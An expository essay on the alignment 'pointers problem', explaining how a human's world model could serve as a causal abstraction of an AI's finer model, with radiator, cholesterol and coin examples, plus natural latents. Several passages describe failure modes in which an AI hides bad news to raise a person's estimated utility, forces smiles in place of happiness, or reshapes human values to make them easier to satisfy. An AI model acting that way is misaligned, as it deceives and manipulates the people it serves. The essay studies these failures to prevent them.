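# Modeling a human's world model as a causal abstraction of an AI's finer model

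## Why human values depend on variables nobody observes

AI alignment studies how to get AI systems to act on what people value. One difficulty is that a person and an AI system may model the same world in different terms. People think about friends, forests and whether somebody is happy. An AI that predicts events better than people do might track many finer quantities, none of them labelled "happy". One proposal is to treat the human model as a simplified version of the AI's that preserves cause and effect, so that each thing a person values has a counterpart in the AI's model. These counterparts are needed because people care mostly about things they infer and never observe.

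### World models and causal models

A world model is an agent's internal representation of what exists and how it behaves, which the agent uses to predict and choose. Someone who hears the kettle click off and gets up to make tea is relying on one. A world model's ontology is the set of variables and kinds of things it uses. A sailor's ontology may include squalls, while a meteorologist's includes pressure gradients and humidity.

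Someone in the next room who hears a kettle click observes the click and infers that the water is hot. The water's heat is a latent variable, which is a variable in an agent's model that the agent infers but does not observe. Nearly everything else in ordinary thought is also latent, from the far side of a tree to a neighbour's mood. Atoms are latent too, since no video of a tree determines where each of its atoms is.

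A structural causal model (SCM) makes this sort of picture exact. It is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes and some noise. For example, a model could have three variables: air pressure, which is latent; the reading on a barometer; and whether a storm comes. Suppose pressure is low on one day in five, the barometer reads low exactly when pressure is low, and storms come on 70 percent of low-pressure days and 10 percent of other days. The model's graph has one arrow from pressure to the barometer and one from pressure to the storm. Because no path of arrows leads back to where it started, the graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

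Someone who sees a low barometer reading should expect a storm with probability 0.7. Pushing the needle down by hand is an intervention, written do(barometer = low), which sets a variable to a value from outside, whatever its usual causes. To work out the effects, we replace the variable's own equation with the chosen value and leave every other equation alone (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018). The probability of low pressure stays at 0.2, so the chance of a storm is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22, the same as without the intervention.

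Choice needs the second kind of number. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of an action as a sum over outcomes y, each outcome's utility U(y) weighted by its probability under the intervention:

EU(x) = Σ P(y | do(X = x)) · U(y)

An agent who put the ordinary conditional probability there instead would fiddle with barometers to keep storms away.

### An agent that values what it cannot see

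In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) used this textbook agent to model a human and asked what its values are about. The agent is Bayesian, meaning it assigns probabilities to whatever it is unsure of and updates them on evidence. Its world model is a causal graph over variables X, and its utility function is u(X). It picks the action a that maximises E[u(X) | do(A = a)], the expected value of u given that it does a. Wentworth also assumes a clean boundary between the agent and its surroundings, which is false of people but avoids one large set of puzzles.

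Most of the variables in X are latent, and u depends mostly on the latent ones. People want other people to be happy, and don't much care what pattern of light reaches their own eyes. A smile is related to happiness roughly as the barometer is related to the pressure. It is usually good evidence, but forcing someone to smile doesn't make them happy. Because a smile may be a rictus grin, someone who cares about the person smiling cares whether that person is actually happy.

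The agent's world model is also lazy in the programming sense. A lazy program can hold an infinite list in finite memory by storing the rule that generates the entries and computing only those it needs. People seem to do much the same, carrying a general idea of how a person works and filling it in for a particular person when a question comes up.

Utility can also be evaluated lazily. In a comment on a later post, Wentworth gives the case where u is a sum, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + ..., and a decision affects only X₃. The agent can then compare its options by the expected value of f(X₃) alone, without evaluating the whole sum, because the other terms are the same for every option. Each term could be one person's happiness. Almost nothing most people do has a foreseeable effect on a random resident of Mumbai, so they never consider that resident when making decisions, even though the resident's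 happiness is a term in u. A person can therefore value the happiness of people she will never meet, think about or know to exist.

The agent maximises the expected value of u over the states it considers possible, but the actual value of u depends on what the latent variables really are. Nothing in the mathematics requires the agent ever to learn that value. For example, someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago has had a good life and never learn whether it happened. In another of Wentworth's examples, a customer pays to have her name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If somebody removes the plaque at the last minute, she has lost what she paid for, though she may never know.

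### What do the latent variables correspond to?

People experience the latent variables in their models as things in the world rather than as parts of a model. The variables seem to point at these things, which is why Wentworth called this the "pointers problem", a name he borrowed from earlier posts by the researcher Abram Demski. The problem is to work out which latent variables in an agent's model correspond to anything in the world or in another agent's model, and what they correspond to. An answer must also define "correspond" precisely enough that a designer could build an objective on it.

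Some variables in a human's world model have a decent chance of corresponding to something in the world. "Tree" names a pattern found all over the Earth, and an observer who examines one tree learns something about the next. An alien with a very different world model could notice that. "Ghost" and "perpetual motion machine" probably don't correspond to anything.

Wentworth works through three cases, and they fail for different reasons.

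In the first example, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing her pictures from possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one of those worlds, a genocide is happening in an obscure country. Unless the AI already knows that this matters to her, the pictures probably won't draw her attention to it, and she will rank that world level with a peaceful one. If a picture of a news broadcast happens to show a mass grave, she ranks that world low, but the AI may conclude that she dislikes mass graves in the news. The problem is that her estimate of u differs from u itself. The AI optimises the estimate, and the easiest way to raise it is often to keep bad news from her. This diagnosis assumes that u has a true value.

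Suppose a person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to seem happy to her. If there are no ghosts, what should the AI do? Many readers answered that it should do nothing, since nobody is there to please. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) changes the example to block that answer. It imagines a society where people explain honesty, diligence and the rule against murdering one's relatives by what pleases the ghosts of their ancestors. A member who learns that there are no ghosts could keep the rules without the explanation, drop every value she had explained that way and live for dancing and physical pleasure, or work out which values she would have come to hold anyway. She may not trust her first reaction, and an AI that simply predicted that reaction and acted on it would not serve her well. This version seems to me to avoid the original's weakness, because even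 with no ghosts to please, the AI still has to deal with the other values she had based on them.

The third case concerns people one will never meet. If nothing a person does will noticeably affect them, her choices carry no information about how much she values their happiness. Here the obstacle is behaviour as a source of evidence, and a comment under Wentworth's post shows how deep it goes. Write o for what the agent observes and z for the latent variables, and define a new utility function over observations and actions only:

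v(o, a) = Σ P(z | o, do(A = a)) · u(z)

An agent that maximises v, which depends only on what the agent sees and does, makes exactly the same choices as one that maximises the expected value of u, which depends on hidden variables. No amount of observation can therefore distinguish the two agents.

Halpern and Piermont prove that an observer can recover a decision-maker's causal model, probabilities and utilities from her preferences over interventions, provided those preferences satisfy certain axioms. But people reveal few such preferences in ordinary life. Demski raises the same worry about representation theorems in general. Savage's theorem, for example, requires preferences over every possible mapping from states to outcomes, including many nonsensical ones. De Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* argues that because people care about much more than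 their actions can show, an AI must predict the rest of their values from a limited sample.

### The dilemma

Even if an AI had a person's utility function u written out in full, it would still have to choose a world model in which to apply u. Every input to u has a meaning in the person's own model, but that model predicts badly, so plans made with it will go wrong. The AI's model predicts well, but it may contain no variable for "happiness" or "ghost", in which case u can't be evaluated. Wentworth compares this to imitating grep, a program that searches text, without any access to text.

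Improving the AI's model of the world does not remove the dilemma. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt had already warned that an AI that treats human values as a latent variable in its own model will get them wrong if that model is wrong. Wentworth thinks the problem is worse because the inputs to those values are latent variables in the human's model, and AI designers cannot choose that model.

Asking a person to rank pictures doesn't solve these problems, as the genocide case showed, because her rankings reflect only her estimate from the pictures. The AI might instead describe its possible actions and let her rank those. She would then be reporting the expected value of u given the AI's action, under her own model. This requires enough processing power to trace the consequences, a model accurate enough to trace them correctly, and a way to represent the action in that model. A premodern thinker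 asked to rank plans for genetic engineering would lack even the last. The accuracy requirement is also unusual, because we normally check a model against the observations it predicts, but here the model has to be right about latent variables, which may not correspond to anything in the world.

A reader commenting on Wentworth's post raised a simpler objection. An advanced AI will understand English, so it will know what people mean by "happiness", and the word will refer to the right variable. This is perhaps the most natural objection to the whole problem, and it has some merit. One reply was that even if the AI has a matching concept, the designers still have to find it and connect it to what the AI pursues. Another commenter separated two senses of understanding. An AI might know which things in its own model a person's words refer to, or it might only be very good at predicting what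 people do when they hear and use those words. Fluent conversation is direct evidence of this predictive ability, but it leaves open whether the AI also knows what the words refer to in its own model.

### Several problems under one name

Part of the confusion is that "the pointers problem" came to cover a cluster of difficulties, which Demski pulled apart. In the background is Goodhart's law, the tendency of an approximate measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it hard. That is why a rough pointer to human values won't do. He then lists five problems:

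- People lack the processing power to evaluate their own values, so somebody has to say what evaluating them better would mean.
- Designers cannot write human values out in full, and need some compact instruction that directs a system to learn them.
- Behaviour fits too many combinations of values and beliefs, and a preference for simple explanations does not single out the right one.
- An AI may use a different ontology from the one in which people's values are written.
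- A system told to satisfy human values, while still unsure what they are, may have a reason to change them into something easier to satisfy.

Demski reads Wentworth as writing mainly about the mismatch of ontologies, with some of the first problem mixed in. The hidden genocide example is largely about the first problem, and the example of people one never meets is largely about the third. Only the ghost example is directly about ontology. The distinction matters because solving one problem can leave the others unsolved. For example, an AI could have a perfect record of what somebody values and still be unable to find those things in its own model.

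His example of the mismatch is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that produces the symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another, with no hidden condition causing them. A latent variable can be worth including in a model just because it makes prediction simpler or faster. People then treat it as something that exists and come to care about its value. People who cannot hold the detailed picture in their heads might want to be rid of depression, while an AI tracks every linked symptom and has no variable for depression. The AI could do a great deal of good with what it knows. It should not try to convince people that depression has been cured, and it would waste its knowledge if it used their cruder model instead.

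The problem is related to Peter de Blanc's earlier "ontological crises", in which a single agent replaces its own world model and must decide what its old goals now mean. Demski and Vanessa Kosoy both answered Wentworth that an AI should take into account the person's own beliefs as well as her utility function. The proposal here starts from the relation between the person's model and the AI's. Perhaps the person's "depression" is a summary of the AI's many symptom variables, much as "temperature" summarises the motion of many molecules. If changing the details and then summarising them gives the same result as changing the summary directly, the human's model is a coarse version of the AI's, and the AI can identify what the person values in its own terms while still using the finer model to predict.

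## The first view: carry values along a causal abstraction

If a person's world model is a coarse version of an AI's, the AI can use her utility function u without rewriting it. An abstraction map τ takes each state of the AI's model to a state of hers, where u already applies. The AI can predict the result of an action in its own detailed model, map the predicted state x to τ(x), and apply u, so the carried-over utility of x is u(τ(x)). This avoids the dilemma over which model to use, because the AI predicts with its own model and uses the person's model only to fix what the inputs of u mean.

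The proposal grew out of a series of posts that Wentworth collected under the title *Abstraction 2020*. The posts were meant to develop a theory of abstraction for embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it can't hold a full copy and has to work with a summary. The summary is only good for making decisions if it correctly predicts the effects of the agent's own actions. Causality researchers had started to define this property a few years earlier.

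### Why matching predictions is not enough

Suppose designers look in the AI's model for what the person calls "air pressure" and mistakenly pick the position of the barometer's needle. The match looks perfect as long as they only observe. Only an intervention reveals the mistake, because lowering the pressure makes a storm more likely and pushing the needle down doesn't.

A map from "happy" to "smiling" could pass the same kind of test among people who smiled only when they were happy. An AI that acted on that map would manipulate their faces into smiles rather than make them happy.

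A causal abstraction rules out such maps by requiring the two models to agree about interventions as well. This gives a guarantee about choices. Write ω(i) for the intervention in the person's model that corresponds to intervention i in the AI's. If the models agree about the effects, then

E[u(τ(x)) | do(i)] = E[u(y) | do(ω(i))]

where x is a state of the AI's model and y a state of the person's. The AI computes the left side and the person would compute the right, so they rank these actions in the same order. The AI still has something to contribute, since it can also evaluate actions that her model is too coarse to describe.

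### Exact transformations

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two causal models at different levels of detail describe the same system. A litre of gas contains around 10²² molecules, but an engineer who heats it reasons about temperature and pressure. Her reasoning is sound if it gives the same answer as changing the motion of every molecule and then calculating the new temperature and pressure.

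Their definition gives each model a list of allowed interventions. Call the detailed model L and the coarse model H. Then H is an exact transformation of L under τ if some function ω from L's interventions to H's satisfies

τ(P_L under do(i)) = P_H under do(ω(i))

for every allowed intervention i. On the left, somebody intervenes in the detailed model and then coarsens the resulting probability distribution with τ. On the right, she translates the intervention first and carries it out in the coarse model. Mathematicians describe two routes that always end in the same place by saying that the diagram commutes.

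The function ω must also be surjective, so that every intervention in the coarse model has at least one counterpart in the detailed one. It must preserve order as well, meaning that if one detailed intervention extends another by setting more variables, its translation must extend or equal the other's translation.

For example, an AI's model of a room might have two radiators, R1 and R2, each 0 (off) or 1 (on), and a temperature T = 15 + 3R1 + 3R2. The person's model has a single heating variable, H, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and T = 15 + 3H. The map τ sets H = R1 + R2 and leaves T unchanged.

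| AI's model | Result, after τ | Person's model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(R1 = 0, R2 = 0) | H = 0, T = 15 | do(H = 0) | H = 0, T = 15 |
| do(R1 = 1, R2 = 0) | H = 1, T = 18 | do(H = 1) | H = 1, T = 18 |
| do(R1 = 0, R2 = 1) | H = 1, T = 18 | do(H = 1) | H = 1, T = 18 |
| do(R1 = 1, R2 = 1) | H = 2, T = 21 | do(H = 2) | H = 2, T = 21 |

The diagram commutes in every row. If the person likes the room at 18 degrees, u(τ(x)) is highest when exactly one radiator is on, and the AI can pick whichever radiator is cheaper to run.

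Cholesterol shows what goes wrong when no such map exists. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their trials contradicted each other. The total is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and one will harm the heart while the other helps it. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no definite effect on heart disease, and Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that no exact transformation leads from the model with two kinds to the model with only the total. If someone wanted an AI to lower her total cholesterol, the AI could help or harm her heart, depending on which kind it lowered.

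Exact transformations can also be chained. If the person's model is an exact transformation of the AI's, and the AI's is an exact transformation of a still finer model, then the person's model is an exact transformation of that finer model too. So a good match with an accurate AI would connect her values to the world, not just to the AI's picture of it.

### Unrelated models that pass the test

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) showed that the definition also admits pairs of unrelated models. Their construction applies, for example, to a model of a kettle and a model of an election. The only intervention allowed in each model is the empty one, which changes nothing. Each model assigns probability 1 to a single state, with the kettle boiling in one and the incumbent having won in the other. If τ maps every state of the kettle model to "the incumbent has won", the coarsened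 kettle model and the election model both assign probability 1 to that state, so the equation holds. A constant map in the other direction also works, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

Beckers and Halpern think that part of the trouble is the freedom to choose convenient probabilities. They therefore define a uniform transformation, for which every probability distribution over the detailed model's background conditions must have a matching distribution in the coarse model. Call a full setting of those background conditions a context, c. They prove that the requirement is equivalent to the existence of a function τ_C, from contexts to contexts, such that

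τ(L(c, i)) = H(τ_C(c), ω(i))

for every context c and allowed intervention i, where L(c, i) is the state that the detailed model reaches. The two routes now have to agree case by case, and no choice of probabilities can hide a disagreement in a rare case. That matters for carrying values, since a map that works only in ordinary circumstances is little help once an AI has made the circumstances unusual.

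As the example stands, this doesn't exclude their unrelated pair, although they say it does. A constant τ turns every distribution over kettles into the same certain election result, and the election model can always match that by putting probability 1 on the right context. Their later requirement that τ be surjective, introduced for a different purpose, does exclude the pair. It means that every state of the coarse model must come from at least one state of the detailed one.

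Researchers also disagree about whether probabilities belong in the definition of abstraction. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) builds causal models from probabilities and the changes that interventions make to them, without underlying equations. A definition of abstraction that ignores probabilities makes no sense in that framework.

### Deriving the interventions from the map

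Another weakness is that we can choose ω separately from τ. Beckers and Halpern give an example of two models with the same two variables, which could be "smiling" and "happy". In one model, smiling causes happiness. In the other, the two have separate causes. Suppose the allowed interventions in the first model set only the smile, and those in the second set both variables to the same value. Let ω pair "make her smile" with "make her smile and make her happy", and let τ leave all the values unchanged. The two models then agree in every case, even though they disagree about whether forcing a smile makes her happy.

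The repair is to calculate ω from τ. Take all the detailed states in which the variables have the values that the intervention gives them, and apply τ to each. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states that fit some coarse intervention, that intervention is the counterpart. Otherwise there is none. In symbols, where Fit(X = x) is the set of all states in which X has the value x,

ω_τ(do(X = x)) = do(Y = y) when τ(Fit(X = x)) = Fit(Y = y).

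This explains why switching on one radiator without setting the other, though an ordinary action, has no counterpart in the person's model. Setting R1 = 1 and R2 = 0 leaves only states with H = 1, so its counterpart is do(H = 1). Setting R1 = 1 alone leaves the second radiator either on or off, so H could be 1 or 2. No intervention in the person's model leaves exactly those two values open, because do(H = 1) and do(H = 2) each leave only one, and doing nothing leaves H = 0 open as well.

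The AI can still evaluate it, because it knows whether the second radiator is on and so can predict the temperature, apply τ and then apply u. But it has no prediction from the person's model to check the map against.

Beckers and Halpern call H a τ-abstraction of L when three conditions hold:

- τ is surjective.
- Some surjective function τ_C makes the case-by-case equation hold for every allowed intervention, with ω_τ in place of ω.
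- The allowed interventions in the coarse model are exactly the counterparts of those in the detailed model.

They required surjectivity to stop the coarse model from containing extra detail. Suppose the person's model has a variable for whether her ancestors' ghosts are content, and everything else in the model depends on it. A map could set this variable to "content" for every state of the AI's model. The two models would then always agree, however absurd her model's predictions about discontented ghosts. Surjectivity rules out this map because no state of the AI's model maps to a discontented ghost. But taken strictly, it also disqualifies the rest of her model because one variable refers to nothing.

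### Strong and constructive abstraction

A τ-abstraction still depends on the list of allowed interventions, and a short list can leave many differences between the two models untested. If the list contains only the empty intervention, the equation compares only the states the models reach without intervention. Strong abstraction removes the choice of list by requiring that every intervention in the coarse model have a counterpart in the detailed one, and that the equation hold for every detailed intervention that has a counterpart.

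Some sensible summaries are not strong abstractions. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its mass, velocity and height in the detailed model, and by its kinetic and potential energy in the coarse one. Setting only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, because velocity and height could be anything, so the rule pairs this intervention with the empty intervention in the coarse model. But making an object heavier changes its energies. The energy model is therefore not a strong abstraction, although it is a τ-abstraction if the list of interventions contains only the empty one and those that set all three quantities together.

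Another of the paper's examples is a 100-by-100 pixel grid, where the coarse model separately counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so setting one count can restrict the other. Many things people value may overlap in this way. For example, a society's fairness and freedom probably depend on some of the same facts.

Constructive abstraction is the strictest of Beckers and Halpern's definitions. It is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable gets a cluster of detailed variables to itself. If the coarse variables are Y₁ to Yₙ, the detailed variables divide into separate clusters Z₁ to Zₙ, plus a leftover cluster that the map ignores, and

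τ = (τ₁, ..., τₙ), where τᵢ computes Yᵢ from Zᵢ alone.

The radiators fit this definition, with R1 and R2 in one cluster and the temperature in another. A 99-voter model condensed into three group totals and a result also fits. The condensed model has no variable for a single vote, just as the person's model has none for a single radiator.

With a constructive abstraction, designers can identify which variables in the AI's model determine each variable that people value. If "happiness" is a function only of certain variables in that model, they know what to connect to the AI's goals. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, apart from minor technical conditions, and expected constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice. Overlapping concepts like the two pixel counts don't fit the definition, and it is unclear how many human concepts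 overlap this way.

### Approximate abstraction

Few summaries are exact. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure how far a summary is off by following both routes around the diagram and taking the distance between the endpoints:

d_τ(L, H) = min over τ_C of max over i and c of d( τ(L(c, i)), H(τ_C(c), ω_τ(i)) )

The maximum selects the worst combination of intervention and context, and the minimum selects the best way of matching the two models' contexts. H is an α-approximate abstraction if this error is at most α. If the error is zero, H is an exact τ-abstraction.

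Suppose the second radiator is slightly stronger, so that T = 15 + 3R1 + 4R2. Then H = 1 covers both a room at 18 degrees and a room at 19, depending on which radiator is on, but the person's model has to give a single temperature for do(H = 1). The best choice is 18.5, which is wrong by 0.5 either way. The equation T = 15 + 3.5H gives this value and is exactly right when both radiators are off or both are on, so the error is 0.5 degrees.

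Whether half a degree matters depends on what the person wants from the room. Someone sitting in it won't notice the difference, but it could ruin a batch of vaccine. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the user, and note that a researcher who doesn't care about a variable can give it no weight. For carrying values, the natural distance is the difference in utility.

They also offer a less strict measure, which averages the error over the ways people are likely to carry out a coarse intervention. If people who want H = 1 use the first radiator nine times in ten, a model that gives 18 degrees for H = 1 has an expected error of only 0.1 degrees, though its worst error is a full degree. Beckers and colleagues defend averaging with the example of setting a room to 70°F, which nobody takes to include superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average is 70°F.

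That seems reasonable for human engineers, but much less so for an AI that is searching for the action with the highest u(τ(x)). The AI has no particular reason to prefer the methods people have in mind, and if the map overrates some strange method, the search is likely to find it. This is Goodhart's law again, and it is a reason to prefer the worst-case measure, taken over everything the AI can do.

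Errors in the AI's model can also grow when τ maps them to the person's model. Beckers and colleagues show that if the AI's model is off by at most α, the person's model may be off by kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ magnifies an error. For smooth variables such as temperature, k may be small, but for a variable such as "alive", a tiny error about the state of someone's heart could change the value completely.

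The same paper describes a more encouraging case from earlier work by Chalupka and colleagues, who learned a coarse causal model from detailed maps of wind and sea temperature in the equatorial Pacific. One state of the model's sea temperature variable roughly matched El Niño, a concept that people already used. This was a favourable test because the data included sea temperatures and El Niño is conventionally defined as an average of these over a region, whereas nobody has a comparable definition of happiness.

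### Does the definition pick out one map?

An AI that acts on a person's values needs the right τ, but none of the definitions guarantees that τ is unique.

Suppose a person's model contains "happy", which good news causes, and "sad", which bad news causes in the same way and with the same probabilities. Swapping the names leaves the model unchanged. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that relabelling variables is always an exact transformation, and that exact transformations can be chained. So if the correct map is exact, the map that sends the AI's variables for happiness to "sad" and those for sadness to "happy" is exact too. Requiring a constructive abstraction doesn't rule out the swap, because every variable stays in its own cluster. Both maps pass every test of interventions, but an AI using the wrong one would bring people bad news when trying to make them happy.

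Real people's models are less symmetrical. Most people believe that happy and sad people sleep, talk and plan differently, and any one of these differences rules out the swap. But an asymmetrical human model doesn't guarantee a unique map. For example, the AI's model might include the flat next door, which has identical radiators. A constructive abstraction may ignore leftover variables, so one map can use the variables for the person's own flat and another those for the neighbour's, and both commute. It would be more worrying if a map used the AI's representation of what the person believes about her flat instead. Without limits on its complexity, a map can match almost any causal model to almost any neural network.

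The obvious remedy is to anchor some variables from outside. The person and the AI can both read the thermometer on her wall, so any acceptable map must match that reading in her model to the same reading in the AI's. The causal relations then have to connect everything else to the anchored variables, which rules out mapping her model to the neighbour's flat. How well this works for happiness depends on how much the anchors and her causal beliefs together constrain the map, and some of those beliefs will be false.

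### What if the person is wrong about causes?

Every definition so far treats the person's model as correct, exactly or within some error. But suppose she believes each step of heating adds 5 degrees when it adds 3. Her model has T = 15 + 5H, the AI's has T = 15 + 3R1 + 3R2, and she wants the room to be at 20 degrees.

The right map takes each temperature to itself. Under that map her model fails, because with both radiators on she expects 25 degrees and gets 21, an error of 4. A different map, which takes 15 degrees to "15", 18 to "20" and 21 to "25", has no error. It makes her model a perfect constructive abstraction of the AI's, so her false belief counts as true. An AI that uses this map will heat the room to 18 degrees and count her wish for 20 as fulfilled. Designers who minimised the error d_τ would choose this map.

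A thermometer prevents this for temperature, but it is harder to prevent for variables that nobody can measure. For example, if someone overestimates how happy a pay rise makes people, the map could match their "very happy" to whatever state a pay rise really produces.

A variable that a person values can therefore have a referent even if her whole model is not a correct abstraction of the AI's. The woman with the radiators is wrong about heating, but her word "temperature" still refers to the temperature. Doctors who were confused about total cholesterol could still refer to heart disease. The AI needs only the referent to carry a value over. Requiring the whole model to be correct is unnecessary and may even produce the wrong referent, as it did here.

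The causal requirement is still needed to rule out the barometer's needle and the insincere smile. The map has to fit enough of her beliefs about causes to identify what she is talking about, while allowing some of the others to be false.

### Checking mechanisms one at a time

Recent work suggests a way to do this. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, bring most of the existing definitions under a single scheme, and report that the field has no consensus on which of them suits which situation. They describe an abstraction as a relation between queries, the questions that somebody can put to a model, such as what follows from setting certain variables. The basic equation is

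τ ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ

where the operation on the right of each ∘ comes first. Answering the detailed query Q_L and then coarsening must give the same result as coarsening the input and then answering the matching coarse query Q_H. In category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine, maps that satisfy such an equation across a whole family of queries form a natural transformation.

Their scheme separates two directions that earlier definitions combined. A downward abstraction starts from a coarse query, such as "set the heating" with the value left open, and finds the matching detailed query, "set both radiators". An upward abstraction starts from a detailed intervention and finds its coarse counterpart, if one exists. Lorenz and Tull show that constructive abstraction is fundamentally a downward abstraction. For carrying values, the downward direction gives the meaning of the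 person's questions in the AI's model. Checking an AI's plan against her expectations requires the upward direction, and some interventions have no coarse counterpart.

They also define a stronger relation, mechanism-level abstraction. A mechanism is the rule that produces one variable from its direct causes. This relation requires every mechanism in the coarse model to match some arrangement of mechanisms in the detailed one, so matching answers to queries are not enough.

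A switch that always turns on exactly one of two equal radiators shows the difference. The switch changes R1 and R2, but their sum stays at 1, so the person's model can treat the heating as fixed, with no arrow from the switch. Interventions give matching results in the two models, and the abstraction is constructive. But her rule for the heating leaves out the switch, while any detailed account of the two radiators has to include it, so no mechanism-level abstraction exists. For deterministic models, Lorenz and Tull prove that a constructive abstraction extends to the mechanism level exactly when any influence one cluster has on another goes through the clusters for the second variable's direct causes in the coarse model. They leave open whether every constructive abstraction of practical interest meets this condition.

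Comparing mechanisms one at a time could help with false beliefs. Suppose the woman who is wrong about her heating also believes, correctly, that an alarm sounds above 22 degrees. The stretched map fits her belief about heating, but it turns a real 21 degrees into "25", so her model predicts an alarm that doesn't sound. The right map breaks only her belief about heating. With just these two beliefs, each map breaks one mechanism. Each further true belief she has about temperature, such as when butter softens or when she needs a jumper, favours the right map. With enough of them, the false belief stands out as the exception.

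This depends on most of her beliefs about the valued variable being true, and on her errors not all being in the same direction. That is very likely for temperature but less clear for happiness, because people who overestimate the effect of a pay rise may well overestimate the effects of a promotion and a bigger house too.

### Which interventions matter

A strong abstraction must cover every intervention in the person's model, which can be too strict a requirement because some of those interventions may be meaningless. Beckers and colleagues ask what it would mean to change the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its pressure and volume constant. Similarly, a person's model may allow an intervention that sets "happy" directly and leaves everything else unchanged. In the AI's model, a drug and a reconciliation with a friend might both count as ways of making someone happy, with very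 different results. Either "happy" is too broad, as "total cholesterol" was, or the person had only some of those ways in mind.

Strong abstraction also requires too little, since it tests only those actions of the AI that have counterparts in her model. The AI's most useful and most dangerous actions may be ones she cannot describe. The map still gives these actions a utility, but the definition includes no check on that utility. A medical AI that adjusts one molecule in a patient's blood is like somebody turning on a single radiator, except that the consequences may be far outside anything the patient's model was built for.

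The best candidate for carrying values would keep the form of constructive abstraction where it fits, with each valued variable computed from its own cluster, but it would not require the person's whole model to be right. It would anchor the map to things that both she and the AI can observe, and it would allow a false belief when most of the beliefs around it match. The error should be measured in utility, as the worst case over the AI's available actions. Where her model has no counterpart for an action, designers would need another way to check the map, such as describing the predicted result to her in terms she understands.

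## The second view: rely on variables that any good model must contain

To find a causal abstraction, designers need both the person's model and the AI's, and must then choose among maps that may fit equally well. Another approach starts with the person's variables alone. Some of these may be so closely tied to shared observations that every adequate model contains them in some form. If room temperature is one of them, a person can count on an AI having it even if nobody has looked inside the AI.

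Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when she can count on this. They start from a problem made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine: two models can make identical predictions while having completely different internal structures. Suppose two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, have learned the same probability distribution over two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each explains it with their own latent variables, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. Alice wants to be sure that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers. For carrying values over, Alice is the person and Bob is the AI.

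### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if the observables are independent once Λ is fixed:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, early rolls of a die with an unknown bias are evidence about later rolls, but only because they are evidence about the bias. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the later rolls from the early ones.

Λ satisfies redundancy if each observable is enough by itself to determine it:

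Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which a viewer can tell from any small patch of the bicycle's frame.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two chunks of gas some distance apart. You can work out the temperature from either chunk, and once you know it, the molecules in one chunk carry almost no information about the molecules in the other. The position of one molecule in the first chunk is not redundant, because you can't work it out from the second chunk. Whether the gas is above 20 degrees is redundant but doesn't mediate, because among gases above 20 degrees, a very hot first chunk still makes a very hot second chunk more likely.

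In practice the conditions hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The entropy H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X₁. A fair coin toss, for comparison, has one bit of entropy. The redundancy error ε_red is an upper bound on both H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂). With two observables, the mediation error ε_med is an upper bound on I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ when Λ is known.

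An earlier version of the theory used "stochastic" natural latents, which the observables don't have to determine. The post that introduced *Natural Latents* calls that version mediocre because its guarantee was weaker and came with an awkward caveat.

### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

Suppose that Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and that another variable Λ′ is redundant over them. Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that Λ then determines Λ′. Roughly, the mediator must contain any information that appears in both observables.

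The exact case has a short proof. For a fixed value of Λ, let p be the probability that Λ′ has a given value v. By redundancy, Λ′ = v exactly when f₁(X₁) = v, and also exactly when f₂(X₂) = v, so these two events always happen together, with probability p. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so the probability of both events is also p². Therefore p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. This holds for every v, so Λ determines Λ′.

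When the conditions are only approximate, the uncertainty about Λ′ has a limit:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol thinks every bias of a coin between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is approximately redundant, because the two batches will almost always have the same median unless the coin is nearly fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

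A rough check gives much the same redundancy error. After 1,000 flips, Carol knows the bias to within about 0.03, so she is seriously unsure of the median only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6 percent of the time, and her uncertainty is then close to one bit, so her average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits. We can also tighten the guarantee to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly, which leaves only one of the two redundancy errors above zero.

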